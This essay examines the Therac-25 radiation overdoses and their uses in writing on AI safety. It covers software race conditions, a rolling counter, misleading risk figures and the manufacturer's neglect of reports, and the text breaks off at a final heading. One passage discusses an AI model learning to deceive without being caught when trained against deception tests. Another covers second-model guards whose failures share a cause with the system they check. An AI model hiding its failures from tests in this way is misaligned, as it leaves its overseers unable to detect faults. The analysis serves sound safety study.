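# What the Therac-25 accidents do and do not teach about AI and machine learning safety

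## The Therac-25 accidents and the lessons drawn from them

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, had it ready for sale in late 1982. Eleven went into use, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the effects. No official body ever held a full inquiry. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which a computer scientist and a lawyer pieced together from lawsuits, depositions and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

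Writers on artificial intelligence cite the Therac-25 as a warning, although a programmer wrote its rules line by line and nobody would now call it AI. Most current AI consists of learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. A chatbot, for example, runs on a neural network, a very long sequence of simple calculations using numbers called weights. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with examples or a score and adjusts the weights slightly until the output improves. The weights determine how the network behaves, but no engineer chose them one by one. How far the lessons of the 1980s apply to learned systems depends first on what went wrong then.

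### Two beams and a turntable

A medical accelerator speeds up electrons to form a beam. The electron beam can treat a tumour near the surface directly. For a deeper tumour, the machine fires the electrons at a target that gives off X-rays, which penetrate further. The Therac-25 could deliver both treatments, so a hospital needed only one machine.

The two modes need very different beam currents. In electron mode the current is low, and magnets sweep the beam across the treatment area to spread it thinly. In X-ray mode a cone-shaped filter called a flattener evens out the X-rays, but it absorbs so much of them that the electron beam needs about 100 times the electron-mode current to deliver a useful dose.

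The equipment for each mode sat on a turntable. One position put the scanning magnets in the beam's path, and another put the target and flattener there. The "field light" position held only a mirror and a light for aiming, and the beam was never supposed to come on in it. If the current was set for X-rays but the turntable was not in the X-ray position, a concentrated electron beam about 100 times too strong would go towards the patient with no target or flattener in the way.

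Older machines guarded against this with electromechanical interlocks, devices that block a dangerous action unless a safety condition is met. Here, the condition was that the turntable was in the correct position. In the Therac-25, software took over much of that work. The computer turned the table, read its position from three small switches, and controlled whether the beam could fire.

Operators had little chance of noticing an overdose. The intense beam saturated the chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the console showed 6 units delivered out of a prescribed 202, along with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a "treatment pause", the machine's label for a minor problem. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken. The operator pressed P for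 "proceed", as she always did after a pause. The patient was getting up from the table to look for help when the beam hit him a second time. Stoppages of this kind were routine. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 on some days, all apparent underdoses.

### Six overdoses

Absorbed radiation was then measured in rads. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and a dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it. The patients in the Therac-25 accidents received far more than that, but on small areas of the body. The figures below are estimates from Leveson and Turner, and clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different doses on different machines.

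| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, 3 June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder; survived | Her oncologist: the disease or a normal reaction. AECL: improper scanning was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, 26 July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer, 3 November 1985 | Passing failure of a turntable switch |
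| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | No figure; much lower than in 1987, the hospital concluded | Chronic ulcer and dead tissue; survived with minor disability after surgery | Hospital: "cause unknown". AECL: not the machine |
| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications of the overdose five months later | Electric shock |
| Tyler, Texas, 11 April 1986 | Over 4,000 (hospital's test); 25,000 (AECL's test) | Died of the overdose, 1 May 1986 | Software error, once the hospital had reproduced it |
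| Yakima, Washington, 17 January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications of the overdose, April 1987; already had terminal cancer | A different software error |

The Hamilton patient should not be counted among the overdose deaths, because her autopsy found that she died of cancer. It also found that she would have needed a hip replacement had she lived. In *Fatal Dose*, the journalist Rose (1994) attributes the last Yakima patient's death to both cancer and the overdose. The Marietta patient died in 1990 when a truck hit her car.

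AECL found a well-supported explanation only for the last two accidents, in April 1986 and 1987. The April explanation then also accounted for the March 1986 accident. For the first three accidents, Leveson and Turner conclude that there is no way to determine which software errors were involved. Rose states as fact that the error behind the 1987 accident also caused the 1985 accidents at Hamilton and Yakima, but Leveson and Turner report this as speculation for Hamilton and unproven for Yakima.

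### Why it kept happening

Leveson and Turner name four contributing factors. AECL had no procedure for following up every report of harm. It trusted its software too much and removed hardware interlocks. Its software engineering was "presumably" below an acceptable standard, and people believed its unrealistic risk assessments. The evidence is much stronger for some of these factors than for others.

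AECL's failure to follow up reports is well documented. In June 1985 Tim Still, the physicist at the Marietta clinic, asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. Still told Rose that when he raised the matter with colleagues, AECL telephoned to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof, but he is the only source for that call. The patient sued, and AECL had formal notice by November but opened no investigation. In August 1986 its quality assurance manager told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that AECL had received no report of the incident before March 1986, only some "rather odd questions" from Still.

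After the Hamilton accident, AECL sent an engineer and found weaknesses in how the switches reported the turntable's position. But its letter asking American users to check the equipment by eye didn't mention that a patient had been hurt. So the staff at Yakima knew of no other injury when they wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986 about a woman with striped burns on her hip. AECL's technical support supervisor replied on 24 February that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage, gave two pages of reasons why an overdose was impossible, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then, AECL knew about the Hamilton injury and the Marietta lawsuit.

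The first Tyler overdose came 25 days after that letter. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalls AECL's staff telling him they knew of no overexposures either. An independent firm ruled out electric shock, the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later it fatally injured another man. This time Hager and the operator worked at the console until they could produce Malfunction 54 on demand, by editing the prescription as fast as a practised operator would.

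AECL disputes this history. In a statement to Rose, it said it had reacted quickly to accidents in "the 1986 to 1988 time-frame" and that the 1993 article was inaccurate in places, but its spokesman would not say where. Half of the accidents happened in 1985, as Rose points out, so this defence leaves out the period when a proper investigation could have done the most good. Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, but much of the case against AECL rests on the company's own letters.

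The Therac-20 offers something close to a controlled comparison for the Therac-25's missing interlocks. AECL had built this earlier machine with the French company CGR. Its software shared routines with the Therac-25's, but it kept independent circuits to monitor the scanning of the beam, plus mechanical interlocks. After the Tyler deaths, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, looked for the same fault in a Therac-20 that his centre used for teaching. Its fuses and breakers had always tripped when a new class started, sometimes three times a week, and then the machine would run normally for months. Borger found that beginners edited the treatment screen in odd ways, and that certain editing sequences triggered the software error that had killed two men in Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off when this happened, so the error only blew fuses.

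The comparison is imperfect because the two machines differed in other respects. It is still the best evidence available on any of the four factors, because the machines shared the same software error but had different protection around it. It also shows that a clean safety record can reveal little about code, since the Therac-20's circuits prevented the injuries its software error could have caused.

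AECL seems to have made a related mistake with the Therac-25 itself. Leveson argues in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to a 1995 book on system safety, that the company confused reliability with safety. The software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. The Tyler machine alone had treated more than 500 patients over two years. But treating 500 patients without an accident is consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk as high as one in 170 per patient.

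AECL also received specific advice to restore an independent check. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator asked for one that November, and the clinic's lawyer did the same in January 1986. AECL agreed to fit one only after the sixth accident. The regulator had also wanted any dose-rate malfunction to shut treatment down completely, so that operators could no longer restart it by pressing P. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

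The evidence on software engineering is thinner. Leveson and Turner write "presumably" because they had no access to AECL's records of how it developed and managed the program. They did establish that one person wrote the software over several years, in assembly language (a notation close to the processor's own instructions), building on code from a still older machine. No AECL employee who testified about the software in one of the lawsuits could describe the programmer's training or experience. When the FDA asked for a test plan, AECL answered that no single plan existed. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

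The program's design also made it prone to race conditions, faults in which the result depends on the relative timing of processes running at once. Several tasks shared the same memory without proper coordination. Both errors that investigators eventually found depended on an operator pressing a key at a particular moment, so ordinary testing would probably have missed them. But the Therac-20 had one of the same errors and hurt nobody, so poor engineering cannot be the whole explanation.

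### Numbers that left out the software

AECL's risk figures themselves did harm. In March 1983 the company analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it, with a probability for each. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. The only computer failures it counted were those caused by faulty components or by disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. On that basis, and without justifying either number, the report assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (one in a hundred billion) to "computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "computer selects wrong mode".

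These may have been reasonable estimates of hardware failure, but nobody can tell. They had no bearing on what happened at Tyler, where the hardware worked but the software combined the settings for one mode with the turntable position for the other. The analysis had assigned a probability of zero to the most important cause, the software error.

AECL gave a worse figure after the Hamilton accident. It changed the switch arrangement so that a single failed switch could no longer give the computer false information, and told its customers that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner can only guess how AECL derived this. A switch of this kind typically has a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, and if an accident now required that failure in addition to the failure of other interlocks, multiplying the probabilities would give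 an improvement of roughly that size. The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent and a bad switch caused the accident in the first place. AECL's engineers never reproduced a switch failure, and in its final report to the FDA on Hamilton the company conceded that it could not be firm about the cause and could "only suspect" one.

The staff at Yakima had the improved switches and the letter. When their patient developed burns three months later, they suspected the blocking trays used to shape the beam, then her chemotherapy, and then her heating pad, which they X-rayed to compare its wires with the stripes on her skin. David Judd, the physicist there, told Rose, "Based on that letter we figured it couldn't be the machine." Leveson adds that AECL relied on the letter's figure when it dismissed Yakima's report. The calculation behind that figure left out software errors, yet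 the figure helped lead both the hospital and AECL to discount evidence that could have revealed one.

AECL kept making such claims. In September 1986 it assured the FDA that its planned corrections would improve safety by "many orders of magnitude". The second Yakima overdose happened in January 1987, before the hospital had received those corrections, and an AECL manager maintained that they would have prevented it. But AECL had not known about the software error that caused the overdose when it made its estimate, so it could hardly have taken that error into account.

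### "There will always be another bug"

Leveson and Turner argue that blaming the Therac-25 accidents only on a software error, as most earlier accounts did, is misleading and even dangerous. If a coding error were the only cause, the only ways to prevent a repetition would be to write perfect software or to keep software out of dangerous machines, and they reject both. They recommend assuming that any complex program will sometimes misbehave, and designing the machine and the organisation around it so that the misbehaviour does not kill anyone.

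In the everyday sense, the editing error did cause the deaths of the two Tyler patients, because without it they would not have received those overdoses. Leveson and Turner need not deny this. They object to fixing the latest error and then assuming the machine is safe, and the history of repairs supports them. AECL fixed the switches in September 1985, but another accident happened at Yakima in December. In April 1986 AECL dealt with the editing error by telling hospitals to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over the contacts. In January 1987 an unrelated error injured another patient. By then the FDA knew of two more software features that could expose patients to unintended radiation, and one of its officials wrote that he was not convinced there were no others. The agency insisted on hardware protection as well as software repairs.

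The Therac-25 accidents were unusual in that they involved coding errors, which limits what they can teach. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come instead from errors in the requirements. The requirements omit a condition the system will meet, or specify the wrong response to it, and the program does what was specified.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reviewed the contributing factors after 30 years and found little improvement. She writes that engineers still replace hardware interlocks with software, in aircraft and nuclear plants as well as in medicine, and that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Audit trails, which the Therac-25 mostly lacked because it had too little memory, are now common, but they produce so much data that people tend to notice the warning signs only after a serious accident. She judges the FDA's first response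 to the accidents impressive and its follow-through weak. Radiation overdoses have continued, and companies still blame operators for errors that the machine's design made likely.

She criticises risk assessment most harshly. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over those 30 years, a probabilistic assessment had helped persuade decision makers that the accident could not occur. This is one expert's experience, and a sample made up only of accidents cannot show how often such assessments turn out right. She contrasts these cases with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bars probabilities about future events from safety decisions and accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years on average. In the 54 years that followed, it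 lost none that the programme covered. Other things about submarines also changed over that period, so the rule on evidence cannot explain all of the improvement.

Leveson also repeats the point about requirements more strongly than she did in 1993. Nearly all standards for safety-critical software still focus on whether the program meets its specification, the statement of what it must and must not do. But she writes that almost all the accidents came from flaws in the requirements.

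## How writers on AI use the Therac-25

Texts on AI that cite the Therac-25 usually give it a paragraph or less, and they draw different conclusions from it. Some predict that AI will get proper regulation only after a comparable disaster. Others warn about reliance on machines whose users cannot see how they work, organisations that trust their own designs too much, or software with no independent protection. The accident record supports some of these claims much better than others.

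### A disaster that forces regulation

One prediction is that governments will regulate AI lightly until it does some obvious harm, perhaps through a medical device, and a public outcry forces them to act. Beacher (2022), who leads healthcare technology research at the firm Omdia, describes a precedent in *The deadly case of the Therac-25*, writing that the accidents led to tighter controls over medical devices. According to *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003), treatment stopped on all eleven machines in 1987, they stayed in service after a refit with the safety devices the FDA required, and nobody reported another accident.

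But that took six accidents over 19 months, and the refit fixed only one product. There is less evidence of a wider effect. Leveson saw little improvement in engineering practice 30 years later. In *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about the future of AI, the physicist Tegmark points out that radiation overdoses killed many more patients at a cancer institute in Panama in 2000 and 2001. The equipment was different, and a confusing user interface led to excessive exposure times. American and Canadian regulators had no authority in Panama, but people there could have read the 1993 article.

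The prediction also rests on a selective list of cases. The list includes disasters that led to new rules but leaves out disasters that changed little and rules adopted without a disaster, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The number of deaths is also a poor guide to the political reaction. The Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 caused no known deaths, yet Tegmark describes a major backlash against nuclear power. Hospitals kept buying computer-controlled accelerators after the Therac-25 killed three people.

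In *New Laws of Robotics*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2020) cites the Therac-25 to show that courts can act where regulators have not. He argues that lawyers have dealt with malfunctioning computers for decades, so AI companies have no good claim to special immunity from negligence suits. The Therac-25 lawsuits produced much of the evidence behind the public account of the accidents. They did less to prevent harm, since AECL opened no investigation when the Marietta patient sued.

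### What the operators could not see

Beacher's main argument is that AI systems and the Therac-25 share the problem of being "black boxes", systems whose inputs and outputs a user can observe without learning what happens in between. He thinks the Therac-25 was a black box because its software was "totally inaccessible" to the people who ran it. He contrasts it with the earlier Therac machines, which technicians set up by hand and which had hardware protection that was easy to understand, such as a fuse that blew if someone selected a dangerous mode.

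He is right about the operators. The console's messages and dose readings misled them, and AECL assured them that overdoses were impossible. His contrast with the older machines is weaker, because the Therac-20's software error was just as hidden. Staff in Chicago saw its fuses blow without knowing why until Frank Borger investigated, but the protective circuits kept the beam off regardless.

Fritz Hager also made progress despite the system's opacity. He and the operator at Tyler reproduced the malfunction from the console, using only the keyboard and screen. Hospitals might have started that work much earlier if AECL had told them about injuries at other hospitals.

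The comparison is also hard to apply to neural networks, because they are opaque even to their developers. The Therac-25 was opaque to its users, but AECL could read every instruction in the program. Doing so was hard work, since the program's development had apparently left very little documentation (*Therac-25 software development and design*). In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, written in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, Luke Muehlhauser collects earlier statements of the difficulty with neural networks, including one from 1999 that developers learn little about why a network produced a given result by inspecting its weights.

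Muehlhauser adds that some systems are open to inspection in principle but so complicated that they might as well be black boxes. A program with 100,000 hand-written logical rules may be no easier to follow than a statistical model with 100,000 parts. And reading the Therac-25's code did not explain every accident. Still, a programmer who finds a bad instruction can change it, while a single weight in a neural network rarely has a meaning that would allow the same repair.

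Beacher's comparison supports modest demands, such as clear error messages and honest answers to customers. It does not support the stronger claim that AI is dangerous because its developers cannot read it, since the Therac-25's developers could read the program that gave six patients overdoses.

The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman makes a more careful version of the argument in *Overcomplicated* (2016). He retells the Hamilton accident, in which the operator tried five times to deliver a treatment and the machine displayed each time that it had given no dose. He blames AECL's failure to grasp how complex software can go wrong. He writes that the mistake is almost easy to see in hindsight, but that problems like this are getting harder to diagnose in newer technology. Hamilton is an awkward example for this claim because, although AECL's neglect of software is obvious in hindsight, nobody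 ever established which error caused the accident.

### Who trusted the machine too much

Some writers draw the lesson that operators can trust a machine too much. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) warns that clinicians may come to rely on AI too heavily. As a precedent, it cites the Therac-25 operators, who it says disregarded troubling signs in their patients because they trusted the machine over their own expertise. Nourbakhsh (2013), in *Robot Futures*, similarly writes that nurses gave expensive machines too much authority and discounted patients' complaints of pain.

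Deference to a machine does not, alone, adequately explain why people at the clinics discounted what patients told them. At Tyler in March 1986, the operator could neither see nor hear the patient. Staff at Marietta and Yakima took their concerns to AECL, which told them that an accident of that kind was impossible. Training clinicians to doubt their AI tools will do little good if the supplier confidently denies every concern they raise.

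System-safety specialists make the fullest organisational argument. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is not so novel that engineers must reinvent safety. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They write that decades of research on disasters show that safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives, organisations and equipment, so a model's good test score cannot establish safety.

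The article's one sentence on the Therac-25 blames overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment "by operators and regulators". It doesn't mention the manufacturer, AECL, although AECL produced the misleading risk figures and the Canadian regulator had asked AECL for an independent check on the turntable 14 months before the last accident. The sentence also fits badly with the article's later warning about "moral crumple zones", a term for people who take the blame when a larger system fails, even if they had little control over it.

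The mistake does little damage to their general argument, which draws on many other cases. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, a test by the risk department showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later after selling bonds at a loss. AECL likewise had warnings that its risk figures were wrong but kept them.

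Kroll and colleagues' AI example is a program that chose which American patients should get extra medical care. It used each patient's past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend less than others on equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias and still missed this. The program worked as designed, so its failure is closer to the flawed requirements that Leveson sees behind most software accidents than to the coding errors in the Therac-25.

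A sceptic can fairly object that "overconfident organisations ignore warnings" fits almost any accident. Investigators work backwards from the disaster, and in nearly every large organisation they can find some ignored warning. Nobody investigates companies that have the same habits but no accident, so we cannot use the Therac-25 to estimate how much danger overconfidence adds. The case does show that following up reports can be worth the trouble, since a proper investigation in 1985 would have had a good chance of preventing some of the later injuries.

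That advice depends on failures coming to light. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published in December 2025, questions whether they will. Its author, who used to assess risks at the oil company ExxonMobil, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may discover a flat spare only in an emergency. If developers train an AI model to pass tests for deception, they may teach it to deceive without being caught, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. The Therac-25's console did not show the overdoses, but the patients felt them, and the machine did not adapt to being tested. Diligent handling of complaints could therefore have exposed its faults, but is less certain to expose those of a model whose training has rewarded concealment.

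The same engineer wants AI companies to state their residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions. The engineer roughly estimates that a well-run refinery accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from any one source. The essay's figure for the chance of human extinction caused by AI is 5–10 per cent, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. The engineer knows of no major AI company that has published anything like a concrete estimate of its own.

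The essay never mentions the Therac-25, though the case is a strong argument against the request. AECL had very precise numbers, and people stopped investigating partly because of them. The engineer concedes that risk assessors normally have years of data and detailed causal models, while AI companies have benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). A number based on so little could reassure the public in the way AECL's 1985 letter about the improved switches reassured the hospital in Yakima.

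### Protection outside the software

The claim about design has the firmest support in the record. A programmer's blog post, *Therac-25, LLMs and the Zen of Python*, uses it to argue against having ChatGPT translate old programs into new languages. According to the post, the Therac-25's errors were already in the Therac-20's software, where hardware interlocks kept them harmless. This slightly oversimplifies the history. Borger's work confirmed only the editing error in the Therac-20, and AECL told the FDA that some of the Therac-25's program came from the even older Therac-6. The argument still holds, even if the AI translates every line perfectly, because a program's safety can depend on a fuse that appears nowhere in the code.

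BTW Media, a technology news site, says AECL's error was to carry over assumptions from a machine with independent protection to one where software had taken over much of that protection. It does not fault code reuse in itself, since old code can be well tested.

Tegmark draws a different conclusion about design. He blames "unverified buggy software" and recommends verification, which means checking that a program satisfies all its requirements. It is unclear whether verification would have prevented the accidents. He also describes the machine loosely, calling the flattener (see *Turntable Positioning*) a "special shield".

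A recent experiment suggests that analyzing a model of the machine could have caught one error. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) tests a simplified mathematical model of the Therac-25 against one requirement, that the X-ray beam fire only when the turntable is in the flattener position. The model meets this requirement when the operator chooses a mode, confirms it, fires the beam and finishes. The researchers then searched for departures from that routine that would violate the requirement. The model still met it with seven added steps, and when the operator pressed "enter" repeatedly. It failed when the operator selected the wrong mode and then changed it, which is how the Tyler accidents began.

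This is good evidence for Tegmark's view, although the researchers already knew about the Tyler accidents. A different error caused the January 1987 overdose. Verification covers only what the model includes, so it complements a physical interlock but cannot replace one.

Both remedies are harder to apply to learned systems. The Therac-25's requirement fits in one sentence, and a switch can measure the position of a turntable. A safeguard that detects when a chatbot is encouraging a user's delusions has to interpret language, so developers tend to use a second learned system as the guard. If both systems learned from similar data, the same unusual message may mislead both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it means the second system adds little protection. Kroll and colleagues list reliance on such "guard models" among the AI industry's bad habits.

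Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the principle that engineers must understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely before they can vouch for it. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, and conclude that designers should rely on machine learning components as little as possible. That is practical where a simple device can check the dangerous action. For instance, a fixed dose limit could constrain an AI system that plans radiotherapy. It is much less clear what a simple device would measure in a system whose only output is advice.

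### Reasoning from one memorable case

Writers can apply safety engineering to AI without relying on the Therac-25. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the whole field that Leveson helped to build. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes radiation therapy machines in its table of safety-critical systems but does not name the Therac-25 there. Its model of success is commercial aviation, where, at the fatality risk of 2022, a person could take one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Muehlhauser's essay does not mention the Therac-25. His example of a dangerous user interface is Iran Air Flight 655, which American forces shot down partly because of an unclear display.

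Other evidence can also reveal problems that the Therac-25 would not suggest. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the course slightly, human champions beat it easily. The closest parallel in the Therac-25 record is the editing error, which appeared only when operators typed quickly. But that error was a specific mistake in the code that programmers could remove, whereas the drone lost because it had learned to fly only one course.

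A writer's choice of example can decide the conclusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates accidents with Mariner 1, a spacecraft lost in 1962 because of a missing hyphen, and warns that a single misplaced character could cause an AI accident too. A reader who starts from Mariner 1 will want more careful checking of code, one who starts from the Therac-25 will want interlocks, and one who starts from the Challenger space shuttle will want managers to listen to their engineers. Each of these measures may be sensible, but none of the accidents shows which matters most for AI.

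Accounts of memorable cases also tend to leave out the successes. Tegmark does better than most. He reports that accidents in robotic surgery were linked to 144 deaths in the United States between 2000 and 2013, but adds that surgeons performed almost two million such operations in that period and that the robots seem to be making surgery safer. Writers on AI usually mention the Therac-25 without saying how many patients it treated properly or comparing the accidents with the cancers that would have gone untreated without it.

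A single case can still refute a general claim. The Therac-25 is enough to answer an AI company that argues its product must be safe because it has worked thousands of times, or because a calculation puts the risk near zero. Both were true of the Therac-25 in 1985, and it was unsafe. A critic needs evidence about the company's own product to show that it is dangerous or that an interlock would fix it.

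## How far the Therac-25's faults could be traced in its code

Sceptics have a more basic objection to comparing the Therac-25 with AI. They argue that the machine ran ordinary code, so its faults were deterministic and fully diagnosable, whereas those of a neural network are neither. A fault is a defect that can produce a failure under some conditions. A system is deterministic if the same starting state, inputs and timing always give the same result. A fault is diagnosable if someone can locate the cause of the failure, show that it produces the failure, and remove it. Investigators did all three for the two Tyler accidents. For the 1987 accident at Yakima, they located the cause and removed it but did not show that it produced the failure. They did none of the three for the other three accidents.

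### Eight seconds at Tyler

The Therac-25's program ran several tasks at once, which exchanged information through shared memory. When an operator typed a treatment mode, the keyboard task stored it as a two-byte code. A task named Hand read one byte and rotated the turntable to match. A routine named Datent (for "data entry") read the other byte and looked up the beam settings for that mode. Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that the turntable and the beam settings agreed.

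Once Datent had loaded the settings, it called a routine that set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. The operator could still edit the prescription during that time, so a delay routine that ran several times while the magnets were being set was supposed to check for edits. But it checked only while a certain flag was on, and it switched that flag off at the end of its first run, so on every later run it waited without checking.

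The prescription at Tyler called for electrons, but the operator had typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, because most treatments used them. She moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e", and pressed the return key until she was back at the bottom of the screen, all within the eight seconds. Hand read the new mode and sent the turntable to the electron position, but Datent never read it. The screen and the turntable position now matched the prescription, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays.

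A related defect in the same code involved a variable that was supposed to show that the operator had finished typing. It showed only that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point, even if the operator had since moved it back up. AECL fixed both defects with short changes. It moved the instruction that cleared the flag, so that the flag stayed on until all the magnets were ready, and it added a variable showing whether the cursor had left the bottom line. This account comes from AECL's description to the FDA. Leveson and Turner tried to clarify that description and say it leaves some questions unanswered.

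The fault was strictly deterministic, but the dose depended heavily on the machine's starting state. The beam stayed on for 0.3 seconds before an interlock cut it off, and the software had adjusted the starting pulse rate to very different values on different machines, so later simulations gave very different doses. The mechanism is known, but nobody can calculate exactly how much radiation either man received.

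### What it took to reproduce the failure

After the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers, one local and one from the head office in Canada, spent a day testing the machine but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. The message was of little help to them. A sheet on the side of the machine explained it as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant a dose either too high or too low. *Therac-25 Accidents*, a medical physicist's 2024 account, lists the obscure message among the causes of the two deaths, along with the machine's failure to shut itself down permanently.

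Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, had a better starting point after the second accident because the operator remembered exactly what she had done. Together they found that fast editing produced the message, but Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to get it at will. He first measured the dose at 804 rads, then realised that the radiation had saturated his instrument. After adjusting it, he estimated the dose at more than 4,000 rads.

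An AECL engineer telephoned the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error. He succeeded after Hager told him to type faster. AECL had failed to find the fault even though it had the source code, which it later refused to show to users. Hager had worked out how to trigger the error with a keyboard and the help of a witness, and the code became useful only once somebody knew which behaviour to look for.

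AECL may have had an earlier chance to find the fault behind the deaths at Tyler. Its quality control manager testified that a "cursor up" problem had appeared in the machine's service mode at Marietta and one other clinic in early 1985, and again that summer. Each time, the company believed it had fixed the problem. Nobody can now tell whether that problem had anything to do with the deaths.

### A counter that rolled over

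The 1987 accident at Yakima began with a routine check of the patient's position. The operator turned the turntable to the field-light position, which puts a mirror in the beam's path, and then gave the "set" command that should have turned the turntable back for treatment. The console showed "beam ready", but the turntable had not moved. When he switched on the beam, a concentrated electron beam struck the mirror and scattered into a patient who was due to receive 86 rads in total.

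Before each treatment, a routine named Set-Up Test ran several hundred times while it waited for the machine to be ready, adding one to a variable named Class3 on every pass. A second task checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero. But Class3 was stored in a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 brought it back to zero, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. According to Leveson and Turner, the operator gave the "set" command at the exact moment Class3 returned to zero.

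*Therac-25 software development and design* explains that the program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once in each cycle, the check lapsed for a tenth of a second about every 26 seconds, and a command given at a random moment had about a 1 in 256 chance of falling in that gap. That rate looks too high, because it would have caused dozens of overdoses over tens of thousands of treatments. Either operators seldom gave the command with the turntable in that position, or the accident needed another condition that the published description leaves out.

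AECL reached this explanation differently from the one at Tyler. Its engineers' tests all indicated that the machine was working perfectly. Meanwhile, the hospital's physicist fired the beam at a piece of film with the turntable in the field-light position, and the result appeared to match a film that the operator had mistakenly left under the patient. This was good evidence of where the turntable had been, but it did not explain why. After a week of checking the hardware, AECL examined the code and found the counter.

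Investigators never reproduced the conditions that led to the overdose, but Leveson and Turner still call the explanation "fairly well established". That seems reasonable, since the flaw was real and would have had the effect recorded on the film. The repair was even smaller than the one for the Tyler bug. Set-Up Test now set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass, so it could never roll over to zero.

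### Three accidents without a cause

For the accidents at Marietta and Hamilton and the first one at Yakima, the evidence was gone before anyone looked for a software error. The Marietta machine's printout of treatment data was disabled on the day of the accident. The staff at Yakima had thrown away the blocking trays by the time they realised the patient's striped burn was abnormal. At Hamilton, AECL found weaknesses in the switches that could let a bad switch mislead the computer, but this did not show that one had misled it.

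Leveson and Turner explain that such cases are hard to settle because false information from a sensor, a wrong command from the program and a brief motor malfunction can all look the same afterwards. Anyone can therefore attribute a software error to a passing hardware failure. Only a record of the program's internal state would distinguish the three, and the machine did not have enough spare memory to keep one.

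Ed Miller, an FDA official, noted in January 1987 that the counter error had probably caused the Hamilton accident as well. The two patients at Yakima had similar striped burns, which suggests a common cause. But the program was so prone to race conditions that Leveson and Turner think an undiscovered error could also be responsible.

The sceptics' claim is weakest on how far the faults could be traced in the code. AECL had the code and still could not explain half of the accidents, because it did not know what the machine had done. An AI company that records each request and answer starts with much better evidence, however poorly it understands its model.

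Inspecting the code had limits too. While correcting the machine, AECL hired an outside consultant to inspect the functions that controlled scanning, energy selection, beam shut-off and dose calibration. The consultant found no path through the code that would make any of them go wrong. But AECL wrote in its final report that it could not give a high level of confidence in scanning and energy selection, because the code was complex and used variables heavily, and time was short. For those two functions, it fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Leveson and Turner doubt even the favourable findings on shut-off and calibration, since they find it hard to see how anyone could call any part of such a program straightforward.

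It was also sometimes hard to confirm that a repair had worked. When AECL sent the FDA its test results for the editing fix, a reviewer pointed out that they showed the fix had failed, because changing the beam type on screen had made no difference to the beam. AECL's quality assurance manager checked and replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. The manager said that he and others had watched the machine behave properly, and that AECL would repeat the test.

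### Searching every sequence of keys

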